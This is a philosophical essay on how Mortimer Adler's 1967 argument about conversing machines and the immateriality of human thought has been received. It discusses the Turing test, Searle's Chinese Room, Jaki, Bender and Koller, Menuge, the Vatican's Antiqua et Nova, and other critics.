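# How Mortimer Adler's argument about thinking machines has been received, from 1967 to the age of language models

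## Adler's argument and what he staked on it

Mortimer J. Adler (1902–2001) was an American philosopher and educator who taught at the University of Chicago and spent much of his career promoting the study of great books. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), he argued that a future experiment with machines could show how human beings differ from everything else on earth. If a machine ever conversed as people do, that would show that matter can think and that humans differ from other things only superficially. If every attempt to build such a machine failed, it would become increasingly likely that human thought requires something immaterial. Adler expected the attempts to fail. Few later writers answer him by name, though many have disputed premises that he shared with older philosophers.

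Adler presented the argument in public lectures in 1966, a year before the book, and was still restating it in 1990. The Center for the Study of the Great Ideas, which he founded with Max Weismann, reprints his chapters and lectures online under separate titles, so several are dated after his death.

### Degree and kind

In *The Question About Man* (2011), a reprint from the book's first chapter, Adler called the question of how humans differ from other things a "mixed question", which neither scientists nor philosophers can answer alone. Philosophers have to work out the possible answers, and scientists have to find the evidence for choosing among them. He counted three possible answers: humans differ in degree, superficially in kind, or radically in kind.

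Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. In *Intellect* (2020), a chapter from his 1990 book *Intellect: Mind Over Matter*, Adler gave the example of two airport runways, one longer than the other. There could always be a third runway with a length between theirs. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether, and then nothing can lie between them. A gap in a series is not enough to make two things differ in kind. In a 1966 lecture, *The continuity of nature, part 1*, Adler imagined a rainbow with some bands blacked out. The colours on either side of a blacked-out band look different in kind, but uncovering the band restores the continuous spectrum, so he counted the difference as one of degree.

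A difference in kind is superficial when an underlying difference of degree explains it. Ice, water and water vapour really do differ, since people can walk on the first, swim in the second and inhale the third, but their molecules are the same and only the motion of the molecules varies. A difference in kind is radical when no underlying difference of degree explains it, so some further factor must. Adler admitted in 1990 that he hesitated to offer an example of a radical difference from physics or from life below the human level, because someone would probably find a difference of degree underneath. His only candidate was the human being, who would then be the one breach in the continuity of nature.

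In *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation conference paper, Judith Economos (1968) found the definition too loose. She pointed out that it makes every physical object radically different from every other, because no two can occupy the same place at the same time. She thought Adler could probably repair this by restricting which properties count. The looseness does little damage to his argument, since he cared about only one property, the power of conceptual thought.

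### The direct argument

Conceptual thought, in Adler's sense, is the understanding of kinds. A rat can learn to treat triangles of many sizes alike, but only when a triangle is in front of it, whereas a person can understand triangularity with no triangle in sight. The outward evidence of this understanding is propositional speech, the use of language to make statements and ask questions. Adler concluded that humans have both conceptual thought and propositional speech and other animals have neither, so humans differ from them in kind.

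Whether the difference between humans and other animals is superficial or radical depends on whether the brain alone can explain conceptual thought. On the materialist hypothesis, the brain is necessary and sufficient for such thought, and the greater size and complexity of the human brain may explain everything that sets people apart. On the immaterialist hypothesis, the brain is necessary, but an immaterial power has to work with it. Adler held a fairly restrained version of the second view. He liked to say that we see with our eyes but do not think with our brains, although we cannot think without them. He rejected Descartes' picture of mind and body as separate substances, and he accepted that the brain fully accounts for sensation and perception.

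Adler relied mainly on the direct argument, a proof he drew from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. *Is Intellect Immaterial?* (2010), another excerpt from the 1990 book, bases it on two propositions. The first is that concepts are universal. The word "dog" applies to any dog of any breed, whereas "Fido" names one animal. The second is that whatever exists in matter is individual. Nobody has seen, drawn or even imagined a triangle in general, only particular triangles with particular angles. If a concept were an act of the brain, it would exist in matter, so it would be individual and could not be universal. Since people do have concepts, Adler concluded that the power that forms them must be immaterial, and that the same would hold for dolphins if they turned out to have concepts.

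Adler did not think medical evidence counted against this. Aquinas already knew in the thirteenth century that brain injuries can destroy a person's understanding of words and things. Such injuries show that thought needs the brain, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

Adler considered the proof sound, and in 1990 he still called its conclusion "demonstrably true", but he did not want his case to depend on it. In the 1966 lecture *Man and machine, part 1* he only sketched the proof, then said that he would rely mainly on a different, indirect argument. Scientists could grasp the indirect argument at once, because he used it to set them a kind of task they thought they could perform. Materialist philosophers were unlikely to take the proof seriously until scientists had tried that task and repeatedly failed. He still held this view in 1985, when he wrote in *Computers and Robots* (2014)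 that it would be "folly" to expect so subtle an argument to persuade them.

Economos suggested that Adler did not seem fully convinced of his proof, since he was willing to let an experiment overrule it. That may be so, but the lecture gives a simpler motive: he was looking for a test that his opponents would accept.

### Descartes' challenge and Turing's game

The indirect argument comes from the fifth part of Descartes' *Discourse on Method*. Descartes granted that someone might build a machine that uttered words, or even cried out when touched in a certain place. But he denied that it could ever arrange its words into a suitable reply to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

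In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), a lecture he gave at the Aspen Institute in August 1967 under the same title as his book, Adler presented Descartes's argument as a dare. His Descartes says, in effect, that if someone builds a machine that converses as people do, he will admit that matter can think. In the passages Adler quoted in 1966, Descartes treats the inability to converse as a way of telling machines from people, but he makes no such offer. Adler added the offer, which turns the passage into an experiment.

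Adler extended the challenge to neurologists, who might explain conceptual thought by the action of the brain, and to zoologists, who might find an animal that could converse with us. He did not think either group could settle the matter. Neurologists could show only that the brain is necessary for conceptual thought, however much they learned about its part in thinking. The zoologists' best hope was John Lilly, who was trying to establish conversation with dolphins because their brains, relative to body weight, come close to ours. If he succeeded, dolphins would have conceptual thought, but an immaterial power might be at work in them too. A machine leaves less room for doubt, because its builders know what they have put into it.

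Adler thought Alan Turing had taken up Descartes' challenge. He described Turing's game as an adaptation of a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit behind a screen and an interrogator tries to find out which is which by asking them any questions he likes. They type their answers to hide their voices, and they may lie. Adler said that if all three are equally intelligent, the interrogator can only guess and will be right about half the time; to show that he was doing better than guessing, he would need to be right in 85% or 90% of trials. Turing's version replaces one of the hidden players with a machine, which the interrogator has to identify. In 1990 Adler added a simpler variant, the conversational test, in which someone has a long typed conversation with a person and another with a machine, and tries to tell which is which.

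In *The Challenge to the Computer* (2004), which comes from chapter 14 of his 1967 book, Adler restricted the test in two ways, the first of which concerns the kind of machine. He excluded any completely programmed computer, since its program fixes which output follows from which input and the credit belongs to the programmer. The machine he had in mind, which he called a robot, would start with no more than what Turing called "infant programming", a few fixed connections like those of a newborn child. It would have to learn English from experience and teaching, and be capable of mistakes that no mechanical fault fully explains.

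The other restriction makes the engineers' task easier. They need only simulate human conversation, which means getting the same result without replicating the brain processes that produce it, just as aeroplanes fly without flying as birds do. Many differences between machines and people therefore have no bearing on the test, including the fact that machines are not alive.

Adler also declined to ask whether machines can think. He said that "think" has too many senses, and that in some of them machines obviously can. He expected the engineers to need much bigger machines. He put the human brain at 10 to 100 billion neurons and the computers of his day at about a thousand transistors, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not equal or exceed the brain.

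### The conditional

With those restrictions in place, Adler's conditional runs as follows.

1. Propositional speech is our evidence that human beings have conceptual thought, and its absence is our reason for denying conceptual thought to other animals.
2. The same evidence must count for a machine. If a robot that has learned English can converse as people do, it has conceptual thought.
3. The robot consists wholly of matter.
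4. So matter can think conceptually, with no immaterial factor.
5. So human beings need no immaterial factor either, and they differ from other things only superficially in kind.

The second step is a demand for consistency that applies in both directions, so a robot that failed the test would lack conceptual thought, however clever it was in other ways. Adler made this step harder to defend in a 1982 lecture, *Angelism and Politics* (2019), where he called a computer's simulation of thought a counterfeit. To support the third step, he pointed out that the builders would have put in every component themselves, and he dismissed as fanciful the idea that something immaterial might enter unnoticed.

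Adler went from the fourth step to the first half of the fifth without further argument, assuming that if a robot can think conceptually with matter alone, we can too. He gave a reason for the second half in the 1966 lecture *Man and machine, part 2*. He argued that conceptual thought is the root of everything else distinctive in human behaviour, including law, history and the making of machines, so if it does not set humans radically apart, nothing else will. He thought that free will and several central doctrines of Judaism and Christianity would then have to be given up too.

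A machine that passed would also refute the direct argument. The argument's conclusion would be false, so one of its premises or its reasoning would have to be mistaken, and Adler said that its defenders would be obliged to find the mistake.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Adler told his Aspen audience to expect an answer in the next fifty to a hundred and fifty years, between 2017 and 2117. A single success would be more conclusive than any number of failures. It would disprove the immaterialist's prediction that no machine will pass, whereas a materialist, who predicts that some machine will, can always blame failures on the state of the technology, and there is always time for another try.

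Adler argued that every failed machine should still make reasonable materialists somewhat less confident. He appealed to the philosopher of science Karl Popper's principle that a hypothesis gains credibility each time it survives a serious attempt to refute it.

An example with invented numbers shows the asymmetry. The materialist and immaterialist hypotheses each start at 50%. Each attempt to build a conversing machine has a 10% chance of success if materialism is true, independently of the other attempts, and no chance if it is false. Ten failures in a row therefore have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if materialism is true, and are certain if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, ten failures raise the probability of the immaterialist hypothesis to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.35), or about 74%. Twenty failures would raise it to 89%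 and fifty to 99.5%, but it would never reach 100%. One success at any point would reduce it to zero.

These results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. If a materialist thinks the technology is so immature that each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, ten failures raise the probability of the immaterialist hypothesis only from 50% to 52.5%. The drop to zero is just as sensitive, because it requires that a machine have no chance of passing if immaterialism is true. If there is even a 1% chance that a machine could pass without conceptual thought, and the chance under materialism stays at 10%, a success at the first attempt leaves immaterialism at about 9%.

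Economos, who defended the identity of mind and brain, welcomed these terms as "no small gift." Adler had agreed to a test that could conclusively establish her side's position but could not conclusively refute it.

Adler stood by his position when he went through the argument again in 1990, in the chapter on artificial intelligence in *Intellect* (2020). At one point he seemed to drop the asymmetry between success and failure, writing that failure would be just as significant as success. By the end of the chapter, he again treated each failure as only lowering the odds that a machine would ever pass. He now thought it "highly improbable" that one would, in part because no programmer can foresee the turns of a long conversation. But he added that this did not make it impossible, and he urged the technologists to keep trying. Adler wrote that he would admit his arguments were in error if they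 could build a machine able to converse with a human being, even if it never laughed, wept or had moods.

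## Does humanlike conversation show conceptual thought?

Adler's conditional starts from the premise that a machine able to converse as people do would have conceptual thought. Without that premise, a machine's passing the conversational test would not show whether matter can think. Many writers reject the premise, though the critics discussed here were answering Turing or, more recently, people impressed by chatbots, rather than Adler.

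### The case for equal treatment

Nobody can observe another person's concepts, so we infer them from speech. In his 1967 book, Adler wrote that on the same evidence we would be "equally justified" in crediting an unprogrammed robot with conceptual thought. Anyone who accepts this evidence from people but not from the robot needs a reason for the difference. Saying that the robot is a machine isn't enough, because the question is whether a machine can have concepts.

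Turing (1950) had defended his game in a similar way in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considered the objection that a machine might talk well without being conscious. He argued that, by so strict a standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person, and that in practice we politely assume everyone does.

Adler also had a reason for choosing conversation over other clever behaviour. In a 1982 lecture at Notre Dame, he argued that however many answers a machine has stored, the interrogator can always ask another question. He meant this as a reason to expect failure, but it also suggests why success would be impressive, since a machine that kept up would have to do more than look up answers.

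*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, objects that we don't use conversation to decide whether people think. We accept any human being as a thinker on sight, and learn from conversation only how well that person thinks. This is a fair description of daily life, but Adler was asking about species, not individuals. We can't cite membership in the human species as our reason for believing that humans have concepts and chimpanzees lack them.

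A stronger, related argument is that other people have bodies and brains like ours, and we know from our own case that such creatures think, whereas a machine's words are the only evidence we have that it thinks. But immaterialists can't easily use this argument. They believe the brain does not form concepts, so for them a similar brain is weak evidence of the same ability to form them. They could say that other people have human souls like ours, but nobody can observe another person's soul.

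How much the critics have to prove depends on how strong the premise is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the claim that passing is evidence of thought from the claim that passing logically guarantees it. Adler's argument from equal treatment supports only the weaker claim, but he told his Aspen audience that a pass would be "decisive", which requires more. A critic can undermine that stronger claim by showing that a machine might plausibly converse without concepts, even if conversation still counts as evidence of thought.

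### Jaki's denial that computers understand a single word

Stanley Jaki was a Hungarian-born Benedictine priest with doctorates in physics and theology. In *Brain, Mind and Computers*, a summary of his 1969 book of the same name, Jaki (1972) denied that machines can even add. A computer channels electrical impulses along routes its builders laid down. Jaki thought that in doing so it no more adds than a gutter does when it collects millions of raindrops, and that only a mind can find a sum in the result.

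In *Language, Logic, Logos*, a lecture on artificial intelligence, Jaki (1988) made the same case about language. He argued that every word is a universal, since even "this" and "that", which we use to pick out single things, can apply to anything. In his view, understanding a word means grasping something universal in a particular thing, and a machine can't do that because its parts and operations are all singular. This is essentially the direct argument applied to computers.

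Jaki deliberately refused to grant that a computer could understand even one word. If it could, he saw no way to deny that it could understand all the others, along with the grammar that connects them. So he had little patience with critics who granted computers ordinary knowledge and denied them only wisdom, creativity or purpose.

Functionalists would dispute Jaki's step from singular parts to a lack of understanding. They define a mental state by how it connects perceptions, behaviour and other mental states, not by what it is made of. Every printed copy of the word "dog" is a single patch of ink, but its meaning is general because of how people use it. A state inside a machine might be general in the same way if the machine used it to recognise any dog and to reason about dogs it had not encountered. Brain cells are singular too, so Jaki's argument counts against computers only if it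 also counts against the brain, and although Jaki accepted that it does, materialists do not.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport raises another challenge in *Will AI Succeed?*. He argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. Jaki could have conceded this, because he claimed that a machine might compute everything without understanding anything.

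Adler and Jaki knew of each other's work but barely discussed it. Jaki's 1972 paper cites *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* only for Adler's remark that Roman Catholics and Orthodox Jews were now alone in defending an immaterial principle in human beings, and his 1988 lecture does not mention Adler. In 1990, Adler mentioned Turing's claim that a conversing machine is possible in principle and referred readers to Jaki's 1969 book for "the argument to the contrary".

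By 1988, at least, Jaki's argument did not depend on such a machine being impossible. He expected programmers to get much better at imitating human discourse, and he warned against ever defending the human mind by pointing to programmers' failures. He compared that defense to invoking God to explain whatever science had not yet explained, which left theologians without an argument when scientists found the explanation.

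That advice is the opposite of Adler's strategy. Rejecting Adler's premise protects immaterialism from a successful machine, but it also takes away the support that Adler hoped to get from unsuccessful ones. Repeated failures support immaterialism only if they are more likely under immaterialism than under materialism. In the earlier numerical example, ten failures supported immaterialism because only materialism gave a machine any chance of success. Suppose instead that a machine can converse without concepts, so that each attempt has a 10% chance of success under either hypothesis. Ten failures then leave the probability of immaterialism at its initial 50%, and so does a success. If the chance of success under immaterialism is 5%, ten failures raise that probability to about 63%, while a success at the first attempt lowers it to 33%. Jaki accepted the loss of support from failures because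 he thought the direct argument was enough.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion about computers without assuming that concepts are immaterial. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters in the book, which tells him which shapes to pass back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise has only symbols and rules for handling them, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

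The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the papers, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The man then contains the entire system, but he still doesn't know what a word of Chinese means. Functionalists can reply that his ignorance doesn't settle the question, because if memorising the rules set up a second, Chinese-speaking pattern of thought in his head, the English speaker might have no access to it. This may sound far-fetched, but so is memorising a rule book large enough for open-ended conversation, and it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about either.

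Searle also considered the argument from equal treatment, put as the objection that behaviour is our only way of knowing that other people understand. He answered that the issue was what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He thought understanding must be more than producing the right symbols, since the man in the room does that without understanding. This answer works only if the thought experiment shows, as it is meant to, that the room contains no understanding.

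The rule book could contain rules for revising its own rules in response to new conversations, and the man could follow those without understanding Chinese either. So it would not have helped Adler much to reply that the room is the kind of fully programmed computer he had excluded from the test.

Searle's Chinese Room argument gives a reason to doubt that a talking computer understands language, but it doesn't support the immaterialist view of the intellect. Searle believed that brains produce understanding through their biological powers, and that an artificial machine with the same powers could understand too.

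### Adler's counterfeit argument

In Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a speaker points out that a man who fooled the interrogator in the original parlour game would not become a woman by doing so. Functionalists can agree and still defend the test, because for some activities, such as playing chess, a perfect imitation is the real thing. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like playing chess or like being a woman.

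In the 1982 lecture, Adler sided with the critics. He began with the materialists' own admission that we need two languages to describe a thinking person, one for what an observer could find in the brain and one for what the person reports from within. He argued that we need only the observer's language to describe a computer, because it does not experience the thought it appears to have or know that it is thinking. He concluded that its simulation of thought is "only a counterfeit".

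This is hard to reconcile with the test, which since 1967 had required only simulation. In 1990 Adler predicted that AI machines "will not have consciousness", yet he promised to admit his error if one of them could converse. If thought without awareness is counterfeit, a conversation with a machine that lacked consciousness would not have shown that he was wrong. Even in 1982 he did not carry the argument through, since the next point in his outline is that the success of machines would support the materialist.

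His reason for the counterfeit argument was that the computer has no experience of its thought. A robot would not acquire experience simply by learning English instead of having it programmed in, so the same reason applies to it, though he may have meant the argument to cover only programmed computers.

A more promising way to make Adler consistent is to treat his test as a test of what is needed to explain human conversation. Earlier in the lecture, he argued that if machines can never match human performance, the power of the brain can't fully explain that performance. By the same reasoning, if a machine did match it, we would no longer need an immaterial power to explain how people talk, even if the machine had no thoughts. That would remove one piece of evidence for immaterialism, but it wouldn't show that matter can think, which is what Adler had said a pass would show. An immaterialist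 could still appeal to inner awareness.

The counterfeit argument is also hard to reconcile with Adler's own demand for equal treatment. An observer could describe a human brain, like a computer, entirely from the outside. We also describe people in terms of their experience because they tell us about it, and a machine that conversed as people do would produce such reports too. Adler would have needed a reason to believe people's reports but not the machine's.

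### Words and the things they stand for

Adler did not always judge by performance. In the same lecture he dismissed the "talking" chimpanzees of the period because of how they had acquired their symbols, which he thought only pointed at things and never expressed a concept. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have raised a similar objection to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

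Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects those marks to what a speaker intends to communicate. That intention usually concerns something outside language, so a program trained only on form has nothing to learn meaning from. They imagine a model trained on a great deal of English text and a large, separate collection of photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping, but nothing in its training connects the word "dog" with the animals in the photographs.

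The argument suits followers of Aquinas because Aquinas held that people acquire the concept of a cat by perceiving cats and abstracting what they have in common. If speaking in subjects and predicates proves that a speaker grasps universals, and only an immaterial power can grasp universals, then a fluent chatbot must have an immaterial intellect. The argument lets Thomists avoid this conclusion by saying that a chatbot does not really predicate anything. A person who says that a book is blue has seen the book and is attributing a colour to it, whereas the chatbot has produced a likely string of words.

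One functionalist answer is that text is connected to the world, because people wrote it about real things and the patterns in their writing reflect how those things behave. A program could therefore learn a good deal about dogs from text. Another answer is that the objection depends on how a particular machine learned. It doesn't apply in the same way to a system trained on pictures paired with descriptions, and it barely applies to the robot Adler had in mind, which would learn English from experience and teaching. A Thomist who says that even this robot would only be finding statistical patterns rather than abstracting concepts is relying on the direct argument again. Gyula Klima, a historian of medieval philosophy, does so openly. He argues that because computers process information in matter, any universality that information has must be borrowed from human concepts. A machine's success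 or failure in conversation could not be evidence for or against this view.

Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, relies partly on Searle and defends an immaterial soul, though he leans towards Augustine's view of it as a substance, not the Thomist view. He does not cite Adler. He grants that language models produce work for which a person would need intelligence, but names five powers that he thinks they will probably never have:

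- insight into why something is true
- awareness of where one's own reasoning is leading, as when a person notices that she is going round in circles
- the free will to stop
- knowledge that some truths are necessary
- creativity that goes beyond recombining what already exists

Insight bears most directly on Adler's premise. Menuge's example is the rule that from "if P then Q" and "P" we may infer "Q". A language model can pick up the rule from its training text, but it would have picked up a fallacy just as readily from different text, so Menuge compares it to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. A student who has followed the proof will keep the rule through months of exposure to bad reasoning, whereas a model retrained on bad reasoning will soon drop it.

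The comparison is not quite fair. Retraining alters the model's internal connections directly, which is more like operating on the student's brain than giving her bad arguments to read. People who grow up among bad reasoners often reason badly too. Menuge is right that finding a rule is different from seeing why it holds, but a functionalist will ask what seeing why it holds involves, beyond being able to prove the rule, explain it and defend it against objections. An interrogator could test all of these abilities in conversation.

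The argument about endless loops has a similar weakness. Menuge accepts that programmers can add software to detect many such loops, but he says this makes a different machine, whereas a person who notices a loop remains the same person. Whether the machine is different depends on where one draws its boundary. If the detecting software was there from the start, the machine can stop itself without any addition. Menuge answers that a conscious self, unlike a machine, has no separable parts, but a materialist would dispute that premise.

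Adler's five powers differ in how far experiments can test them. Creativity shows in what a machine produces, so repeated failures to produce anything new would support him, and a success would count against him. But if a machine could give every right answer and every right explanation and still lack insight, no such test could show whether a machine has it.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note published by two departments of the Holy See in January 2025, objects to judging intelligence by performance at all. It says the Turing test assesses a machine by whether it gives suitable responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated", and leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility. The note holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows through bodily experience and relationships, and that AI can carry out tasks but does not have "the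 ability to think".

Adler had set aside most of that list, since he did not care whether the machine laughed or wept. The exception is abstraction, which he thought conversation would reveal. On abstraction, the note mostly restates the disagreement. A functionalist can accept that people learn through their bodies and still ask why something that learned in another way could not have concepts.

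The Vatican also raises the moral concern that treating human and machine intelligence as equivalent may lead us to value people for the work they can do. It says that an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering all keep their dignity, even though they are unable to perform. But this argument is about what gives people their worth, and one can accept it while still treating conversation as evidence of thought.

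The note acknowledges that AI can produce text indistinguishable from a person's, and that we can no longer assume we will know which we are dealing with. The Vatican can concede this because it bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, not on the failure of machines. Adler, by contrast, told his Aspen audience that there would be a basis in fact for treating all human beings as equals and as superior to animals only if machines failed "time and time again."

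## Would a thinking machine show that human thought is material?

Even if a machine passed the conversational test and really had conceptual thought, that alone would not establish the conclusion of Adler's conditional, which is about human beings. He also had to rule out an immaterial factor in the machine and show that what is true of the machine is true of us. In his 1967 book, he gave the first task one paragraph and the second only part of a sentence.

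On November 21, 1968, The New York Review of Books published a long essay on Adler's *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* and its predecessor, *The Conditions of Philosophy*. The reviewer guessed that most professional philosophers would place Adler in a "twilight zone" because of his association with Catholic scholasticism and the energetic marketing of the Great Books, but found him intelligent, well informed and unusually careful to show his reasoning. The one serious omission, in the reviewer's view, was the school of Wittgenstein, which insists more than any other that language makes human beings unique.

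The reviewer doubted that Adler was as neutral as he sounded. A short notice in Kirkus Reviews likewise said that he "obviously" favoured the immaterialist side, and called his bias the only blot on a scrupulous book. The reviewer also thought Adler's test was less fair than it looked. Economos had welcomed its terms as generous to materialists, but the reviewer pointed out that immaterialists had the advantage as long as no conversing machine existed, and argued that they would not have to concede even when one did.

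### Could a machine have a soul?

If a machine could converse, an immaterialist could say that engineers had discovered the material conditions under which God gives a body a rational soul. The reviewer thought believers could easily give this reply, because they already hold that God does something similar when a child is conceived.

Adler had considered a version of this reply. The direct argument would require an immaterial factor in anything with concepts, and he granted that the machine could logically contain one. But he refused to take the idea seriously, because it meant supposing that "ghosts or pixies" had crept into the machine while its builders were not looking. He told his Aspen audience that people had suggested to him that a "spook" had entered the machine.

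Adler's joke works against the idea of a spook entering the machine, but the reviewer had in mind a God who gives a soul to any suitable body, whoever made it. A complete list of the machine's parts would not be evidence that God had not given it a soul. In the traditional Catholic view, parents also contribute only matter to a child, and Catholics don't infer that the child has no soul.

Turing had drawn the same comparison in 1950, in answer to the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings but not to machines. He replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. People who built such a machine would usurp God's role no more than parents do, because both only provide a home for a soul that God creates. Turing was not much impressed by theological arguments, but he showed that this objection fails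 on the believer's own terms.

Adler's dismissal is also hard to reconcile with his willingness to credit talking dolphins with an immaterial power. He treated machines differently because we build them, but if God gives the power, it shouldn't matter who assembled the body. Adler needed a reason why God might give a soul to a dolphin but never to a machine. Aquinas could have supplied one, since he thought a soul is what makes a living body alive, and a machine is not alive.

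Ensoulment would protect the direct argument, but human beings would then no longer differ radically from the machine, though they would still differ radically from stones and chimpanzees. The immaterialist would also lose some of the support that Adler expected from failed machines. If God ensouls a machine only when its parts are suitably arranged, a failure may mean that the engineers have not yet found the arrangement, which is also how materialists explain such failures.

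If every machine with the right organisation could think and no other machine could, a materialist would say that the organisation explains the thinking and that the soul adds nothing. The immaterialist would then need an independent reason for believing in the soul, and the obvious one is the direct argument.

The reviewer saw that Adler's confidence in the direct argument made his position awkward. If the argument is sound, either nobody can build a machine that converses or God can give one a soul. Adler said that building such a machine would show the argument to be unsound. But someone as sure of its conclusion as Adler was has at least as much reason to accept that the machine has a soul as to give up the argument. The reviewer expected that, if a machine did succeed, Adler's side would have to concede a little and would then argue that God had given the machine a soul.

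The reviewer suggested that the immaterialist could also dispute whether the machine had passed. Adler's scoring leaves room for this because he expected guesswork to be right 50% of the time but required 85% or 90% as proof of detection. Suppose an interrogator identifies the machine in 70 of 100 trials. A guesser would do that well less than once in ten thousand attempts, so the machine is detectable, yet the interrogator falls well short of 85%. Adler did not say who would win in that case.

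### From machines to human beings

Now suppose that the machine has no soul, so that matter alone does the thinking. Adler concluded that no immaterial factor "is needed" to explain conceptual thought, in a machine or a person. But something can be present without being needed. An electric car shows that cars can run without petrol, but other cars may still use it. Similarly, a machine might think with matter alone while people think with a brain and an immaterial power together.

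Adler widened this gap by asking engineers only to simulate conversation. A machine that passed might work quite differently from a brain, so its success would reveal less about people. A machine that replicated the brain's processes would be much better evidence. Adler set replication aside because Descartes' challenge did not call for it, and he reported neurologists' complaints that too little was known about the brain to attempt it. He also thought neurologists could not fill the gap later by studying the brain directly.

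Materialists can still appeal to simplicity. If matter can produce conceptual thought, and people have enormously complex brains, there is little reason to suppose that people also need an immaterial factor. This inference seems sensible, and it would be stronger the more the machine resembled a brain. But it isn't a proof, so it falls short of the decisive answer that Adler expected from a pass. An immaterialist might have other grounds for believing in the immaterial factor, such as free will or religious revelation.

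A pass would do more damage to the direct argument, which is meant to show that nothing made only of matter can have concepts. A single material thing with concepts would be a counterexample, even if human beings think in some other way. An immaterialist could keep the argument by saying that the machine has a soul. One who says instead that the machine thinks by matter alone but people do not has given up the argument, and needs a different reason for thinking that people have an immaterial power.

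The reviewer thought the direct argument was bad anyway, and compared it to an argument about locks. A lock is a wholly material, individual thing, but its function of securing a door is universal, since it can do so on any number of occasions. The reviewer suggested that by Adler's reasoning, a lock would need an immaterial part.

The comparison shows that an individual object can have a general power, but not that having a concept is such a power. Adler could have replied that the lock does not understand anything. Even a lock that opens for any key of the right shape responds only to the key inside it, much as Adler's rat responds to triangles only when it sees one. A person can think about triangles when none is present. To complete the reply to Adler, a materialist has to explain how a physical state can be about a whole kind of thing, which the lock comparison doesn't help explain.

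### Conceivable intermediates

The reviewer also doubted that Adler had established a real difference in kind. Adler counted a difference in kind as only apparent if intermediate cases could have filled the gap. The gap between human beings and other animals is wide, but the reviewer could imagine dolphins, or a lost tribe of Neanderthals, with the abilities of a fairly bright four-year-old, and other creatures with greater or lesser abilities. If such intermediates are possible, the human difference is one of degree by Adler's own definition, whatever machines turn out to be able to do.

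Adler illustrated real differences in kind with whole numbers, since none lies between 6 and 7. The reviewer objected that numbers are conceptual and so a poor guide to how we classify animals. Followers of Locke and Hume hold that people draw the lines between natural kinds partly to suit their own interests. The reviewer added that such a line can still be important, as long as it is firmly established in how we think.

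A four-year-old already makes statements and asks questions, so on Adler's test a Neanderthal who did the same would have propositional speech and fall on the human side of the line. This weakens the Neanderthal example, because a real intermediate would have to lie between having propositional speech and lacking it.

Charles Hartshorne, an American philosopher known for his work on God and on Whitehead, found a better example in newborn babies. His essay *Mortimer Adler as Philosopher* (Hartshorne, 2007), first printed in The American Scholar around 1972, points out that newborns have the potential to acquire concepts but don't have any yet. If there is a gap that only supernatural means can bridge, each of us crosses it after birth. Hartshorne thought that apelike ancestors had the potential to evolve into human beings in much the same sense, though it took far longer. An immaterialist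 can answer that the baby has the power of thought from the start but can't use it until the brain develops. That would explain the child's progress, but it assumes the immaterial power that Adler's experiment was supposed to test.

### Adler's classification among Thomists

Adler presented his argument to Catholic philosophers in 1968, when the American Catholic Philosophical Association printed his chapter on computers in its proceedings. Few of them discussed it at length. In *Philosophy as a Way of Knowing According to Mortimer J. Adler*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Asher (1975) found almost no substantial studies of Adler's philosophy. Apart from two other theses, he knew of only one, a 1968 article by the philosopher John Deely about the theory of knowledge in *The Difference of Man*. Asher suggested that Adler's Thomism had put off philosophers who did not share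 it, and that his attacks on universities had not helped. Adler told him that the reasons were mainly psychological and that he hoped the next generation would be less prejudiced.

Deely (1969) made more use of Adler in *The Philosophical Dimensions of the Origin of Species*, a two-part article for The Thomist. He defined a radical difference much as Adler did, and accused Darwin of offering two choices, difference in kind or difference in degree, where there were three. He also extended much of Adler's analysis of human uniqueness to the disputes over how living things differ from non-living things and animals from plants. Adler himself had hesitated to name any radical difference below the human level.

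Deely's framework gives a Thomist who accepts it a reason to doubt that the robot in Adler's test would really be thinking, however well it talked. The framework arranges the radical kinds in a single order, from mere bodies through living and sentient things to rational ones, and each kind has the essential properties of all the kinds below it. Deely took much of this scheme from Adler's own 1940 book, *The Problem of Species*. A robot that could think but was neither alive nor sentient would have the highest property in the order without the two beneath it. Adler said it did not matter to the test that the robot was not alive, but he did not explain where a lifeless thinker would fit in the order.

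### Free choice and the moral line

Adler believed that if a machine passed the test, the result would undermine belief in human free choice and full personhood, as well as a theory about the intellect. In the Aspen lecture, he argued that moral responsibility requires free choice, which in turn requires a non-physical kind of cause. If the brain is sufficient for conceptual thought, he reasoned, people are wholly physical, so they have no free choice and are not persons in the full sense.

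Other accounts of freedom could still be true even if a thinking machine succeeded. One is that an action is free when nobody forces it on us, even if physical causes determine it. Hartshorne rejected that account as firmly as Adler did, but he defended another, on which physical causes never completely determine what any individual thing does. On this view, human freedom is a highly developed form of something found even in atoms. Hartshorne thought Adler rejected this view because it would make the difference between people and atoms one of degree. Hartshorne himself saw no moral need for a sharper distinction, since neither atoms nor apes have political freedom on anyone's theory.

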